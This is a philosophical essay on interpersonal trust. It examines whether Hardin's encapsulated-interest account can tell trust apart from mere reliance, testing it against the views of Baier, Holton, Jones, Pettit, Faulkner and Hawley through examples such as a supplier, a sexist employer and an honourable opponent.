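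Premise 2 is also open to some doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a possible exception, called therapeutic trust. Parents leave their teenagers in charge of the house, believing they may well abuse the trust but hoping it will make them more responsible in time. If the teenagers hold a party, the parents will probably feel disappointed but not betrayed, because they half expected it. Yet many people would say that the parents trusted their children with the house. One could reply that the parents only acted as if they trusted them, and the example is too unusual to be strong evidence by itself.

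Kirton (2018), in *Matters of Interpersonal Trust*, makes a broader challenge by rejecting the view, which he attributes to Baier, Holton and Hawley, that to trust someone is to rely on them in a way that makes betrayal possible. In his view, people are open to betrayal because they need secure attachments and need to belong to a group. A woman might then feel more betrayed by a brother she had long stopped trusting than by a supplier she trusted completely. If that is right, betrayal is a poor test of whether someone trusted, and the argument against Hardin loses its main evidence. But it would still be odd if the brother could betray her without ever having had a claim on her trust, so trust and betrayal can hardly be as separate as this suggests.

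### The confidence trickster and the stranger

Holton's example of a confidence trickster raises a problem for treating reliance on good will as the mark of trust, independently of Hardin's account. The trickster tells an elderly man that he has lost his wallet and needs the fare to visit a sick daughter. He relies on the man's good will towards him, because the plan works only if the man is kind, and he accepts some risk, since the man might call the police. He therefore fits Baier's first definition of trust fairly well, although he does not trust the man. Baier does say that trust attracts confidence tricksters, but she means the victim's trust, not the trickster's attitude to his victim.

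The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Zac Cogley proposed a repair in 2012, requiring a truster to believe that the other person owes her good will. The trickster thinks that the old man is generous, perhaps foolishly so, but knows that he himself has no right to the money. Because he does not believe that the old man owes him good will, he does not count as trusting him. The repair also shifts the account from what the truster predicts to what she thinks she can demand, whereas Jones's early revision added a condition about the trustee's motives.

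Baier herself did not think good will was enough to ensure that people do what they are trusted to do. She imagines going into a lonely library, having judged the few people there to be harmless. One of them, a woman, seizes her from behind and explains afterwards that she only meant to teach Baier to be more careful. Even if the woman is sincere, she has not done what Baier trusted her to do, which was mainly to leave her alone.

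Strangers raise the opposite problem, because people seem to trust them without supposing that they have any good will. One traveller asks for directions in a foreign city and follows them, and another falls asleep on a train beside people he has never met. Baier counted both as trust. Her partial defence is that reasonable trust requires good grounds for confidence in another's good will, "or at least the absence of good grounds" for expecting ill will or indifference. The sleeping passenger meets the weaker requirement. But a traveller in a large city may well have grounds for expecting indifference and still trust a passer-by to give him correct directions.

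The traveller might count on several other motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a commitment to common decency, which a stranger can have without caring about the traveller. Philip Pettit, whose argument Faulkner reports, points out that nearly everybody wants other people's good opinion. Asking someone for help shows that one thinks well of him, and he may then behave well to keep that opinion. Faulkner objects, correctly, that this desire may not outweigh the stranger's other interests, but the motive is still common.

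The desire for a good opinion is an awkward motive for Baier because it is a form of self-interest but is directed at the person who trusts. If the traveller can trust someone whom he takes to be acting from this desire, then self-interest alone can support trust, even between people who will never meet again. Bernard Williams went further. According to Faulkner, he held that trust in the most basic sense is a willingness to rely on someone, with some expectation about their motives, but that those motives can be of any kind, including sensitivity to punishment. That would count a wife's reliance on a husband who fears her spies as trust, which seems too broad.

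One can define good will broadly enough to cover decency, conscientiousness and the wish to be liked. Jones, who had once favoured a broad reading, later worried that this made the term "a meaningless catchall". Such breadth is a particular problem for the argument against Hardin, because the more motives count as good will, the harder it is to explain why a supplier's wish to please a regular customer should not count too. If good will means only warmth or affection, premise 4 is easy to defend, but the examples of the white flag and the helpful stranger refute premise 3.

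### Holton's participant stance

Holton distinguishes trust from mere reliance by the participant stance, an idea he took from P. F. Strawson. On his account, to trust people is to rely on them and be ready to hold them responsible, so that we would feel betrayed if they let us down. This account does not mention the trustee's motive.

The stance handles the earlier examples better than good will does. If the old man keeps his money, the trickster will blame his luck or his technique, but he will not think the old man has betrayed him. The soldier under the white flag is ready to condemn an enemy who fires, whatever he thinks the enemy feels about him. The neighbours would not resent Kant for sleeping in. And the shoppers who count on the guards to frighten poisoners are taking precautions against the poisoners, as they might against wolves.

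Hardin's truster can take this stance. The customer can believe that her supplier is honest because he wants her business, thank him for telephoning about the storm, and be ready to feel betrayed if he cheats. People in business often behave like this. Lahno, drawing on his own experience of using the auction site eBay, observes that buyers tend to express gratitude and a sense of connection when they rate sellers, although the ratings exist partly to give sellers a selfish reason to be honest. This is one man's impression rather than the result of a study, but most people who have dealt with a good local tradesman will recognise it.

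But a customer can also meet all of Hardin's conditions without taking the stance. Another customer has the same beliefs about the same supplier but regards him purely as a source of goods. If he cheats her, she will write off the loss, or sue if it is worth the fee, and find another supplier. She will resent him no more than she would resent a van for breaking down. Hardin would say that both women trust the supplier, while Holton would say that only the first does, which seems more natural. On Holton's view, encapsulated interest is not enough for trust, although a truster need not look for a kinder motive.

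The participant stance is not enough by itself either. A mother with nobody else to send may rely on her careless son to collect her medicine, though she thinks he will probably forget, and be ready to feel let down if he does. She takes the participant stance towards him but hardly trusts him with the errand, because she lacks the confidence that Hardin's conditions supply. A customer who thinks her supplier has a strong interest in looking after her, and who is also prepared to feel betrayed by him, has both the confidence and the stance. It is difficult to see what more an ordinary business relationship would need to count as one of trust.

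Lahno thinks Holton's stance must be supplemented by a feeling of being connected to the other person through shared aims, values or norms. He does not want to require an emotional bond, because people trust promises from those they have no personal relationship with. Sharing an aim is not enough without the feeling of connection, so Hardin's truster does not qualify merely because she and the supplier both want their dealings to continue. The detached customer wants that too but feels no connection. Lahno also warns that penalties can discourage the attitude he describes, because everyone who uses a system of fines can take it as a sign that the others would not otherwise cooperate.

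Hardin could add the stance to his account, but he could no longer say that trust consists entirely in what the truster believes about the trustee's interests, and he would be readmitting something like good will. Strawson understood resentment as a reaction to another person's ill will or indifference, so anyone who is ready to resent her supplier is already demanding some regard from him. This is close to Cogley's proposal that the trustee owes the truster good will. She can predict that he will be honest for as long as her business is worth having and still hold that he owes her honesty once it is worth nothing to him, but Hardin's conditions include only the prediction.

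## Optimism and motive: Jones's objection and the sexist employer

A customer who expects her supplier to be honest because he wants her business is predicting his behavior. In *Trust as an Affective Attitude* (1996), Karen Jones argued that trust is more like an emotion. On her account, a person trusts someone if she is optimistic that his good will and competence will extend to the matter in which she depends on him. She must also expect him to be "favorably moved by the thought" that she is counting on him (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

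Jones added the second condition because people do not always welcome trust. Suppose a man's new neighbour assumes that he will collect her children from school every Thursday. If he resents this, he must be objecting to her counting on him, since he can hardly object to her thinking him kind. Optimism about someone's good will can also exist without trust. A man may be certain that his aunt wishes him well and still not trust her with his medical results, because she would think it kind to tell the whole family.

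### Trust as a way of seeing people

Jones called trust an affective attitude because, like fear or affection, it influences what a person notices and how she explains it. A frightened man hears a stair creak and thinks it is a burglar. If an order arrives a week late, a customer who trusts her supplier blames the weather, while one who distrusts him suspects that he sold her goods to somebody else. Such trust can go beyond the evidence and survive evidence against it.

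Some arithmetic shows why this might be a problem for Hardin. Suppose two customers each think it 90 per cent likely that the supplier is honest. They also know that honest suppliers deliver late one time in ten and dishonest ones one time in two. After a late delivery, the odds that he is honest should fall from 9:1 to

(9 × 0.1) : (1 × 0.5) = 9:5,

or about 64 per cent. The first customer lowers her estimate accordingly. The second never thinks of the delay as a sign of anything and stays at 90 per cent. Before the delay they made the same prediction, so if only the second trusted him, her trust was something other than the prediction.

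Hardin could accept all this and say that the second customer has let her feelings distort her beliefs. A football supporter who overrates his team because he loves it still holds a belief about the team. The first customer may also have trusted the supplier, since people who trust their accountants can still notice when a tax return is late and wonder why. The filter that Jones describes seems to accompany much trust without being necessary for it. Her second condition, about what will move the trustee, is the more serious difficulty for Hardin.

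### Risk assessment, knowledge and power

In 1999 Jones criticised risk-assessment views for leaving out the difference between trust and mere reliance. She expands the criticism in *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, an undated draft that seems to be an early version of an article she published in 2012. She argues that accounts of trust and of trustworthiness must match, because trustworthy people are those it is fitting to trust. If trusting a debtor is just thinking it likely that he will pay, then he is trustworthy whenever he has motives strong enough to make him pay, whether they are fear, habit, vanity or conscience.

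Jones thinks this makes the notion of trustworthiness useless, though she allows that trust, understood as an estimate of risk, can still help explain why people cooperate. If we call such debtors trustworthy, we can conclude only that they tend to pay. Someone who wanted more debtors like them would not know whether to develop people's consciences or enforce repayment. This notion of trustworthiness also leaves out the lender, because it relates the debtor to the payment and not to her.

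Jones takes her example of a risk-assessment view from Gambetta, and her argument against him is good. It does not work against Hardin, because on his account a supplier is trustworthy towards a particular customer. We can also say how to encourage this kind of trustworthiness, for example by making it more likely that the two will deal with each other again. Jones therefore makes a separate argument against Hardin.

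If Lawrence Becker is right that trust of Hardin's sort is only knowledge and power, Hardin's account would again count as a risk-assessment account. In *Trust as Noncognitive Security about Motives*, Becker (1996) understood trust as a sense of security about other people's motives that does not consist in beliefs about them. The supplier's customer seems to illustrate his charge. She knows what the supplier stands to gain from honesty and has the power to take her business elsewhere, and it is hard to say what else her trust involves.

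Farrell's counterexample of the gunman does not refute Becker's claim that all trust based on interests is knowledge and power, because it shows only that some knowledge and power is not trust. Farrell's better answer is that power and trust remain distinct even where power leads to trust. The customer's power to leave may be why her supplier is attentive, but her belief that he is attentive is not itself a form of power.

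On the remaining point, knowledge, Hardin could have agreed with Becker's description. According to Jones, Hardin held in his 2002 book that to trust someone is just to believe him trustworthy, and that only evidence of trustworthiness can make trust rational. He thought that some writers confuse trusting with acting as if one trusted. Someone who extends trust for its benefits makes the same kind of mistake as Pascal, who recommended believing in God because the belief might benefit the believer. The parents who leave their teenagers in charge of the house would therefore only be acting as if they trusted them.

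This leaves little room for Becker's non-cognitive trust, but his charge does not show that we need to make room for it. A woman who knows that her brother would never cheat her knows something about his motives, and few people would conclude that she does not trust him. Whether the customer trusts depends on what the customer's knowledge is about.

Jones tries to account for the parents' trust without denying that trust is directed at trustworthiness. She compares trust with fear, which is fitting when its object is dangerous. Trust in an untrustworthy teenager is not fitting, but his parents may still have good reason to trust him if doing so will make him more responsible. One can accept this distinction and still agree with Hardin that trust is a belief, but it would then be puzzling how the parents could adopt that belief in order to make the teenager more responsible.

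### From good will to being counted on

Jones later gave up the requirement of good will, which she thought too narrow if it meant friendly feeling and empty if it meant more. She doubted that even ill will could be ruled out. She remarks that on a bad morning she may snarl at the whole world and still come through for some of the people counting on her.

In *From Trust to Trustworthiness* she therefore asks what the various motives that philosophers have proposed have in common. A good friend helps because his friend is counting on him, and a conscientious doctor attends to her patients because they are counting on her. Friendship and conscientiousness are different, but both lead people to treat "he's counting on me" as a reason. Jones calls such motives background reason-enabling conditions, and suggests that an account of trustworthiness can mention the reason and leave the background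 open. Her definition runs roughly as follows:

B is trustworthy towards A in some domain if B is competent in it and would treat A's counting on her there as a compelling reason to act.

To count on someone is to make plans that rely on an expectation about him, so that you will be worse off if it proves false. A compelling reason is one that other considerations do not easily outweigh, though a child's accident may outweigh a promise to help a friend move house. Dependence-responsiveness is being moved to act by the fact that someone is depending on you. A person who responds in this way shows some good will, so Jones keeps a little of it in her account, but she denies that it is a separate part.

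The word "would" makes trustworthiness a disposition, so Jones reaches a different verdict on Kant. She thinks he was probably trustworthy about the time, because he was an obliging man and would have cared that his neighbours were counting on him. His walks did not express this trustworthiness, since he took them for other reasons. On Hardin's account, whether Kant was trustworthy would depend on whether he valued his dealings with the neighbours.

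Jones argues that people need a concept like this because a person, unlike a river or a dog, can take into account that somebody else's plans rest on an assumption about what he will do. This alone is not enough for trust. Share traders constantly guess what other traders expect, and may lose heavily if they guess wrong, but however sophisticated their guesses, they are only predicting each other. No trader supposes that the others will hold on to their shares because he is depending on them.

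The account does not require admirable ends. Burglars can count on one another, and a spy who is trustworthy towards a liberation army has to be untrustworthy towards the regime that employs him. Jones therefore denies that trustworthiness is a virtue, because being trustworthy towards one person can require letting another down, whereas honesty never requires anyone to lie.

Jones's account also allows for trust where Hardin's would not. She thinks that trustworthiness can survive in large cities, where relationships are short and people disagree about values, because the mere fact that someone is counting on them is sometimes enough to motivate people, though she does not estimate how often. Faulkner mentions that in experiments people mostly cooperate in the Trust Game even when they play it once with a stranger. This result fits Jones's view, but it also fits a preference for fair shares,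 which a player can have without thinking about the other player's dependence.

### Fear, self-interest and Trifonov

A frightened man has to keep careful track of what his tormentor expects of him. Jones denies that this makes him trustworthy, because he attends to those expectations only as a sign of what would get him punished. She asks what he would do if he were still afraid but knew that his tormentor would not retaliate on this one occasion. He would let his tormentor down, because the expectations themselves never gave him a reason to act.

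Jones makes the same objection to Hardin with a story that he took from Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*. An army officer and a merchant named Trifonov have an arrangement in which they profit privately from army funds. When the officer's posting ends, Trifonov refuses to return the money he has borrowed and denies that there was ever an arrangement. On her reading, Trifonov's own interests led him for a time to act as if he had made the officer's interests his own, but he never had.

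Hardin could agree with Jones that Trifonov was untrustworthy at the end, since by then Trifonov had no further use for the officer. But Hardin would say that Trifonov was trustworthy in the earlier years, when he paid back what he owed, while Jones would say that he had never been trustworthy.

The story doesn't settle this, because Trifonov no longer had an interest in the arrangement by the time he kept the money. We can't expect a motive to work after it has disappeared, and a friend may also stop responding once a friendship is over. The frightened man, by contrast, is still afraid when he lets his tormentor down, so fear evidently doesn't make him responsive. To apply her test fairly, Jones needs someone who still wants the relationship to continue but can neglect the other person on this occasion without endangering it.

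Hardin's supplier will sometimes be in this position. Suppose he wants to keep his customer for years and notices that a batch of her goods will wear out early, but that she will blame her own machines. He loses nothing by staying silent, and his wish for her business gives him no reason to speak. A friend or a conscientious stranger would have a reason to tell her. This case supports Jones better than Trifonov's does, because the supplier still wants the customer's business, yet that motive does not do what Jones requires.

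### The sexist employer

A case associated with Nancy Potter, the philosopher who wrote *How Can I Be Trusted?* (2002), also involves neglect that goes unnoticed. An employer treats the women who work for him reasonably well because he wants to keep them as employees so that he can daydream about having sex with them. The women have an interest in not being objectified, that is, in not being regarded as things for his use. But since they don't know about the daydreams, he can ignore that interest and still keep them.

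The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the case to argue that Hardin's conditions are not sufficient for trustworthiness. The employer values his relationships with the women and takes enough of their interests into account to preserve those relationships, so on Hardin's account he is trustworthy. The women would deny that he is trustworthy if they knew why he employed them. The encyclopedia concludes that he is only reliable.

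This argument combines two complaints, that the employer neglects an interest that matters to the women and that he looks after their other interests for a bad reason.

Hardin has a possible reply to the first. In *Trust and Trustworthiness*, Hardin (2002) wrote that the trustee must take seriously "my interests in the relevant matter". The women can therefore trust their employer about pay, because he would lose them if he treated them unfairly, without trusting him to respect them. This reply is inferred from Hardin's definition rather than taken from his discussion of such a case. It fits Jones's reading of him. She notes that he only sometimes makes the restriction to relevant matters explicit, but thinks he needs it because meddling in interests that nobody has entrusted to you is more likely to spoil a relationship than ignoring them.

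The reply gives sensible results when we look at the women's jobs in more detail. If a competitor offers one of them 10% more, the employer matches the offer. But if a post that would double her salary comes up at another branch, he has a reason not to mention it, because she would leave his office. So on Hardin's account he is not trustworthy about promotion, which is surely right. The account also implies that he will pay her fairly only as long as he daydreams about her.

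The second complaint is harder to answer. Suppose one of the women reads his diary. She now has excellent evidence that he wants her to stay, so on Hardin's account she should trust him about pay at least as much as before. Most people would expect her trust to collapse. This may be partly because she now fears he will act on his fantasies, but suppose the diary also convinces her that he never will. She might still be sure of getting her wages on Friday, but it would seem odd to call that trust.

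Yet the sexist employer's self-interest is probably not the problem. Another employer might keep the same women, and treat them equally well, because their work makes him rich. His motive is just as selfish, but nobody would be surprised to read it in his diary, and his staff could still say afterwards that they trusted him to pay them fairly. The sexist employer, by contrast, uses the women for a purpose that he conceals and that they would refuse to serve if they knew of it.

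In her draft, Jones calls people richly trustworthy if they are trustworthy and also correctly signal what others can count on them for. The employer signals incorrectly, because he lets the women believe that they can count on him for ordinary respect. Hardin's definition doesn't require both parties to understand the relationship in the same way, but he could add that condition to make a similar point without having to require a kinder motive. The women wrongly think that the employer values them as staff, whereas Trifonov and the officer at least agreed about what they were doing.

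A kinder motive would not remove the difficulty either. An employer could be fond of his staff, pay them generously out of affection and still have the same daydreams. The case therefore bears more on deception and respect than on whether people can base trust on someone's interests. The supplier who stays silent about the faulty batch is a better test of that question.

### Pettit and the wish for good opinion

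In *Trust, Reliance and the Internet*, Pettit (2004) defends a position between Hardin's and Jones's. He agrees with Jones that a truster expects her reliance to make a difference to the trustee, but he allows that difference to come from something the trustee wants for himself.

A pedestrian who steps onto a crossing relies on drivers to obey the rules, much as she relies on a bridge to bear her weight. Pettit calls this static reliance. Her reliance becomes dynamic, and counts as trust in Pettit's sense, if a driver knows she is relying on him and she expects this to give him an additional reason to do what she wants. The additional reason need not make him more likely to do it, because he may already have had enough reason.

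She may expect this because she thinks he is loyal or virtuous. Pettit mentions a third sort of person, who is prudent and perceptive, sees that both will benefit from long-term cooperation, and builds on the opportunity she has given him. This person is almost exactly Hardin's supplier. Pettit counts him as trustworthy, as long as the customer shows that she is relying on him and he responds to that.

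She can also trust someone who has none of these qualities, if he wants people to think well of him. Suppose a traveller leaves her bag with a stranger in a station café while she makes a phone call. Leaving it shows that she thinks him honest, and does so more convincingly than telling him would, since she would risk nothing by saying it. If he walks off with the bag, he loses her good opinion and that of anyone watching. Say the bag is worth 20 to him, her opinion 12, and the opinions of the couple at the next table 5 each. With nobody else there he would gain 8 by stealing it, but with the couple watching he would lose 2. The traveller has helped to create the motive she relies on. Pettit compares this to pulling oneself up by one's bootstraps.

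The mechanism seems to work only if the stranger doesn't think about it too much. If he realises that the traveller is relying on his vanity, he can no longer infer from her leaving the bag that she thinks him honest, and he has no good opinion to lose. Pettit replies that people habitually explain what others do by their character, even when the situation would explain it just as well, which psychologists call the fundamental attribution error. So, he argues, the couple will think the stranger honest, and the stranger will expect them to. That may be right, but then this sort of trust works because people keep making a mistake about one another.

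Victoria McGeer objects that the desire for esteem is too manipulative and unstable to support trust, and Jones agrees. Jones adds that what earns esteem often differs from what people are counting on. A host who wants admiration may spend all his money on the wine and forget that one guest cannot eat nuts. Jones thinks esteem works indirectly, since people tend to like those who seem to like them and are readier to respond to the needs of people they like.

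Pettit also disagrees with Hardin about risk. In his view, someone can trust another person while being as close to certain as you like that he will not fail her, because she has still left him free to do otherwise. The gunman has done his best to leave his victim no choice, which suggests another reason why he does not trust the victim.

### Faulkner's condition

Pettit's stranger starts deliberating by thinking of the praise he will get for returning the bag. Faulkner objects that a trustworthy person would think first of the traveller, who has trusted him and is now vulnerable. If we suppose that someone will help only because he wants praise, we think rather badly of him, which we hardly do when we trust him.

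A person can respond to someone's dependence without doing what she expects. Faulkner uses an example to explain this idea in the work of the Danish thinker Knud Ejler Løgstrup. A thirsty traveller asks a man for water from the well in front of his house. The man refuses and goes indoors, because animals have fallen into the well and poisoned it, and he is fetching clean water from a tank at the back. The traveller thinks he is untrustworthy, but he has done what a trustworthy person should. The example favours Hardin's talk of interests over his occasional talk of expectations, since drinking clean water is in the traveller's interest, whatever she expects.

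Faulkner also holds that a trustworthy person's reason to help can be outweighed but does not depend on what he stands to gain. In the earlier supplier example, cheating in a known last round brings the supplier 50 more than honesty. Suppose a second supplier in the same position gives his customer's dependence a weight of 45. Both cheat, but the second acts against a reason he recognises, while the first has no reason to be honest. If the gain from cheating fell to 40, the second would be honest and the first would still cheat.

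Jones has people like the second supplier in mind when she says that many of us are "almost trustworthy". We care that others are counting on us, but not always enough. Reducing the temptation can make such a person trustworthy, because he already has the right reason and needs only to act on it. This makes no difference to the first supplier unless it removes the gain from cheating altogether.

### Reasons and markers

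The calculating supplier considers his customer's dependence only as a means to keeping her business. Jones concludes that self-interest can never lead a person to treat someone's dependence as a reason. But this seems too strong, given one of her own examples.

Adapting a case from Michael Bratman, Jones describes members of a college admissions committee who agree to count an applicant's family ties to the college in her favour. One member agrees because such ties bring in donations, another because she thinks the college has implicitly promised this to its former students, and a third because the committee needs to reason from shared premises. Jones says all of them treat the family tie as a reason. The first member does so on purely instrumental grounds, even if the money goes to the college and not to her. So a consideration can be a reason for someone even if she adopted it because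 it is useful.

A supplier might do the same. Suppose he decided years ago that his firm would never let down people who were counting on it, because that is how firms keep their customers. He no longer asks what he would gain or lose in each case. When he finds the faulty batch, he thinks that the customer is counting on these goods and telephones her, although she would have blamed her own machines. He meets Jones's condition because her dependence now moves him directly, and his interest in her business only explains how it came to do so.

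The supplier may stop meeting it if he reconsiders his policy. Faulkner discusses an argument by David Gauthier that it pays to be disposed to cooperate, because people avoid those who would exploit them, and would-be exploiters therefore miss many opportunities. The argument works only if others can usually recognise who has the disposition. If the supplier's customers can't recognise it, and he is about to retire, keeping to his policy costs him 50 and brings him nothing. If he keeps to it anyway, he is no longer acting for the sake of business. If he drops it, he was responsive to his customers only while he avoided thinking about the alternative, though that may have been most of his working life.

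An encapsulated interest can therefore lead someone to become dependence-responsive, as friendship can, but a person can have the interest without being responsive. The supplier with the policy and the supplier who calculates each time both satisfy Hardin's conditions, but only the first satisfies Jones's. A customer who knows only that her supplier wants her business does not know which kind he is. She can usually tell only from how he acts when he could neglect her and get away with it, and she may not notice if he does.

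## Commitment and distrust: Hawley's objection

On Katherine Hawley's account, the customer does not need to know which kind of supplier she has. She trusts him if she believes that he has a commitment to send her sound goods and relies on him to meet it. Hawley set out this view in *Trust, Distrust and Commitment* (2014) and developed it in a book in 2019. Tallant (2022), in *Trusting What Ought to Happen*, quotes her definitions, which come to this:

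- A trusts B to do X if she believes that B has a commitment to do X and relies on him to meet it.
- A distrusts B to do X if she believes that B has a commitment to do X but does not rely on him to meet it.

If A thinks that B has no such commitment, she neither trusts nor distrusts him in that matter.

Hawley reached these definitions by thinking about distrust, which she believed philosophers had neglected or misunderstood. Not relying on someone is different from distrusting him. The University of St Andrews' *Prof. Katherine Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment* points out that nobody relies on a table to tell the time, or on friends to buy champagne five days a week, but it would be strange to call either case distrust. Similarly, a patient who knows that his doctor will not give him opioids need not distrust her, since she never committed to giving him any. Hawley concluded that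 a theory of trust must come with a plausible theory of distrust, and she tested earlier accounts, including Baier's and Hardin's, against this requirement.

Distrust in a particular matter seems to be a real attitude, even if English has no neat phrase for it. Faulkner has noted that English speakers don't use sentences like "she distrusts him to deliver the post", and Noonan (2021), in *No Trust is Hybrid*, searched Google for the construction and found no examples. This might suggest that philosophers invented the attitude, but people do say "she doesn't trust him to deliver the post", and they usually mean more than that she has made other arrangements.

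Hawley understood commitments broadly. They can be explicit or implicit, weighty or trivial, welcome or unwelcome, and a person can acquire one just by occupying a role. Kelsall (2024), in *Towards a Non-Reliance Commitment Account of Trust*, gives the example of someone who answers a question about whether there is any beer in the fridge and so implicitly commits himself to answering truthfully. Hawley explained commitment through examples like this and did not define it, so her account may be hard to apply where nobody has promised anything.

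### Leftovers for lunch

One of Hawley's cases concerns a person who regularly brings too much lunch to work. In Noonan's retelling, a stingy colleague notices that this person, Harry, always leaves plenty of food in the shared kitchen. The colleague starts eating Harry's leftovers and stops bringing money for lunch. If Harry begins to pack less, his colleague will go hungry but can't reasonably be disappointed in him, because Harry never undertook to feed anyone.

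Hardin would agree that this is mere reliance, since Harry packs too much without thinking of his colleague. To separate the two accounts, we have to change Harry's motive. Suppose he notices what is happening, enjoys the company, and starts cooking extra so that his colleague will keep joining him, but says nothing about it. He now has his own interest in feeding his colleague because he values their lunches together, so a colleague who understands this meets Hardin's conditions for trust. But if Harry is hungry one Friday and eats everything himself, the colleague still has no complaint against him, unless Harry had said on Thursday, "Don't bring anything tomorrow". Harry's interest in the lunches is the same either way, so the invitation must make the difference, as the supplier's telephone call did when he assured his customer about her shipment.

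This supports Hawley, though the line is less sharp than the example suggests. After a year of silent lunches, many people would say that Harry ought at least to mention that he plans to stop, and Hawley can call this an implicit commitment. A supplier who has filled a customer's orders honestly for ten years has probably acquired one too. In such cases, Hardin and Hawley will usually agree about whether the customer trusts the supplier but disagree about why.

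People often make mistakes about one another's commitments. In *How To Be Trustworthy*, a short article introducing her book of the same name, Hawley (2020) describes unwanted trust as a burden. Living up to it can distort a person's own priorities, and refusing can make him look untrustworthy. She thinks we should neither trust nor distrust such a person. So the neighbour who assumes that a man will collect her children from school is wrong to trust him to do it, and would be just as wrong to call him untrustworthy if he did not turn up. Hawley can explain the man's resentment more simply than Jones did, since the neighbour has credited him with a commitment he never took on. Hawley adds that such mistakes are harder to correct when the person making them has more power, as they would be if Harry's manager were eating the leftovers.

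### The honourable opponent

Hawley's case against Hardin concerns an opponent who campaigns to have her imprisoned for crimes she did not commit. As Tallant reports it, the opponent wishes her ill and does his best to frustrate her plans, but he is honest and acts openly. Hawley can't rely on him to help her, yet she need not distrust him.

Hardin explained trust by what the truster expects of the trustee's motives. Hawley supposed that he would explain distrust in the same way, as not relying on someone and having a negative view of that person's motives. Both conditions hold between Hawley and her opponent, so this account implies that she distrusts him, which seems wrong.

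Hardin probably never published a reply to Hawley. He died in 2017, three years after her paper appeared, and neither Tallant nor Kelsall mentions a reply, though both discuss his view alongside hers. A defender of Hardin could still look for a better theory of distrust than the one in her argument, which is her own reconstruction.

He might begin by limiting distrust to particular matters, as Hardin limited trust. If another campaigner wanted the same verdict and would forge a letter to get it, Hawley could distrust the forger while trusting her honourable opponent not to forge evidence. Hardin can draw this contrast, because he allowed that people sometimes trust a man for his honest character. But his account still gives the wrong answer about whether Hawley distrusts her opponent to help her. The opponent has no interest in helping her, she does not rely on him to do it, and she thinks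 he wishes her harm. So if she read Hardin's account of distrust correctly, it implies that she distrusts him to help her, although he never offered to.

The reconstruction also misses some clear cases of distrust. Noonan mentions a postman who is scared of a customer's dog. The customer may well distrust him to deliver the post without thinking that he has anything against her. To include the postman, a defender of Hardin could drop the negative view of motives and say that A distrusts B to do X when she thinks his interest in looking after her interests is too weak to make him do it. But that definition counts far too many cases as distrust. A woman's friends may not be fond enough of her to buy her champagne every weekday, but she does not distrust them for that.

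A bolder defender could accept that Hawley distrusts her opponent. People often say that they distrust their enemies, and a social scientist who wants to predict her behaviour may only need to know that she will avoid the man and hire a lawyer. But she could agree a list of documents with the honest campaigner and take his copies as genuine, whereas she would have to check every page from the forger. A theory on which she distrusts both men leaves out this difference, which a social scientist would want to explain.

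The most promising repair to Hardin's account would in effect add Hawley's commitment condition to it. The repair uses Hardin's own phrase about interests "in the relevant matter", and counts a matter as relevant only when B has taken it on. The postman's round is then relevant, while helping Hawley and the champagne are not. This gives the right answer in every case so far, but "taken it on" just means that B has a commitment.

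None of this shows directly that Hardin was wrong about trust. He could have described trust correctly even if distrust needs a separate theory, since opposites don't always have matching explanations. Still, the champagne and leftovers examples point to the same omission. A cannot tell from beliefs about what B wants whether doing X is any business of B's, and both trust and distrust seem to depend on that.

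### Keeping a commitment out of self-interest

The honourable opponent is at least as much of a problem for Baier. If trusting someone means relying on his good will, then distrusting him presumably means refusing to rely on him because one expects ill will, and this opponent has plenty of it. Hawley generalises the point in *Trust and Distrust*, the opening chapter of her book. She argues that considering distrust reveals problems especially for accounts on which trusting someone involves attributing a certain kind of motive to him. These include Hardin's account and those of several of his critics.

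Her own account has no such condition. In *Trustworthiness*, a later chapter, she holds that people can be trustworthy "regardless of one's motives" for fulfilling their commitments. They only have to avoid leaving commitments unfulfilled, which means being careful about what they take on and diligent afterwards. So someone who promises very little and always does it is trustworthy, but an enthusiastic man who promises more than he can do is not, even if he means well.

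On Hawley's view, if the supplier has promised sound goods and the customer relies on him to keep his promise because she knows he wants more orders, she both trusts him and relies on him strategically. Baier and Jones treated these as alternatives, at least where the supplier's only motive is his own advantage. This does not support Hardin's account, because the customer does not trust the supplier if he has promised nothing, even implicitly, and she has only worked out that cheating would not be in his interest. Hawley objects that Hardin's account leaves out the commitment, and she would object just as much if the supplier's motive were affection.

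An example from Kelsall supports Hawley. Sarah needs someone to look after her cat, and her mortal enemy Anna loves cats so much that she would do it as well as Sarah's best friend would. Kelsall says that Sarah trusts Anna as a cat sitter. This seems right, at least once Anna has agreed to do it, yet Anna has no good will towards Sarah and does not encapsulate her interests. Both women want the cat to be well, but Anna wants this for the cat's sake and would be glad never to deal with Sarah again.

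Other cases suggest that Hawley went too far in setting motives aside. In one of Baier's examples, a wife has reliable spies watching her husband. She believes that he committed himself to being faithful when he married her, and she relies on him to meet that commitment. By Hawley's definition she trusts him, but most people would say that she has the spies because she doesn't. Hawley acknowledged that an account without a motive condition seems to have difficulty explaining why trustworthiness is more than reliability, and the husband illustrates this difficulty.

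Hawley might answer that the wife relies on her spies to keep her husband faithful, not on him to meet his commitment. This answer is easier to give on Noonan's version of the commitment account, which requires the truster to believe that the trustee will meet his commitment "because he recognises it as such". The wife does not believe this about her husband. *Demoralising Trust* also defends a commitment account on which the truster expects the commitment to motivate the person she trusts.

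These versions make motive matter again, but many self-interested people could meet their requirement. The supplier with a fixed policy can treat his promise as a reason, but the supplier who calculates each time does not. Noonan would have to say that a customer who knows this about the second supplier does not trust him. This way of distinguishing trust from reliance is close to Jones's, except that the supplier must respond to his promise rather than to the customer's dependence.

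Kelsall suggests that the required motive depends on the relationship. We expect friends to act out of good will, because mutual good will is part of friendship. We can trust a politician if we believe she is committed to public service, whatever her reason. This explains why people who think of different examples disagree about self-interest. A woman in hospital would feel betrayed if she learned that her friend had visited every day only to keep a useful contact, even if he always came when he said he would, but not if she learned that the man who delivers her groceries comes because he wants her to order again. On this view, Baier was right about friends and Hawley is right about suppliers, while Hardin was wrong about suppliers because he left out their commitments.

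### Presents, plants and a late dinner

Tallant thinks Hawley was right to reject the older accounts but that her definitions need work. In *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust* (2017), he describes a shopper, Hilary, who wants to buy a Christmas present. She knows an online retailer well and is sure it will keep its promise to deliver before Christmas, but she buys the present from a local shop because it is cheaper and she would like to support it. She believes the retailer has a commitment to deliver on time but does not rely on it to do so. Hawley's definition therefore implies that she distrusts the retailer, which is plainly false.

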